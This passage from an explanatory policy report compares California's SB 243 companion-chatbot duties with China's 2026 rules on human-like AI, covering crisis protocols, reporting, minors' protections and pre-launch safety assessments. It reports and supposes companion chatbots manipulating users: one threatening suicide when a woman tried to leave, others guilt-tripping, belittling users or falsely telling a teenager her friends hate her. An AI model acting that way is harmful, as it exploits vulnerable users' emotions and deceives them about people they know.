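The notice, like Anthropic's rule that Claude must not deny being an AI, doesn't help much with invented claims. The protocol could help more. A Character.AI companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to leave, which is the kind of content the protocol should prevent, and the law makes no exception for what a persona's author requested. But the duty is to maintain a protocol, so a single failure wouldn't necessarily break the law.

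In its legislative analysis *SB 243* (2025), the California Legislature describes the bill's aim as addressing "the emotional manipulation risks posed by companion chatbots", particularly around suicide and self-harm. The duties in the final text are much narrower. An operator can allow emotional manipulation such as guilt-tripping, jealousy and possessiveness, as long as it doesn't involve suicide, self-harm or one of the rules for minors.

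People injured because an operator violated SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A user whose chatbot only belittled her would have no claim under SB 243, however badly it affected her, because the operator broke none of its rules. She might still have a claim under other legal duties, which SB 243 leaves in place.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they have. The state will publish data from these reports. A high number of referrals could mean that an app upsets people, that it attracts people who are already in distress, or that it is good at noticing distress. The reports won't include complaints about insults or false accusations, so they can't show how common such messages are.

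These duties may also change. According to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026), SB 300, a bill to amend the section that contains most of them, went to the Assembly's appropriations committee in July 2026 after another committee backed it 12 to 1.

### What China requires

China's rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. Five government agencies issued them, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Daniel closely fits the rules' description of the services they cover. The law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), gives the scope as services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in continuous emotional interaction.

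A Chinese rule for minors could cover some belittling by chatbots. Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, says that services may not generate content for minors that could "trigger extreme emotional responses". A companion that humiliated a 15-year-old or falsely told her that her friends hated her might break this rule if she was likely to be devastated. A mild sneer or gossip that she calmly believed probably wouldn't. The rule concerns the reaction a statement could cause, so it gives a company no particular reason to check whether the statement has a source.

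According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the rules also require providers to assess a service's safety and report to the provincial authorities before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These assessments could reveal a jealous or abusive companion before many people have used it, if they include long conversations with configured personas. An assessment based on single questions would probably miss the problem.

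### Whether the law should go further

A general ban on insults would have the same problem as a word filter, and a ban on false statements about real people would also cover stories that users make up with their companions.

Lawmakers could regulate how a chatbot responds to a user's objection more easily than they could regulate its tone. The chat log shows whether a user told the chatbot to stop questioning her and whether it continued, so a court wouldn't have to decide how much sarcasm is too much. A similar rule could require the chatbot to answer honestly when a user sincerely asks whether a claim about someone she knows is true. A company could test for compliance with both rules before release, and users could still create unpleasant characters.
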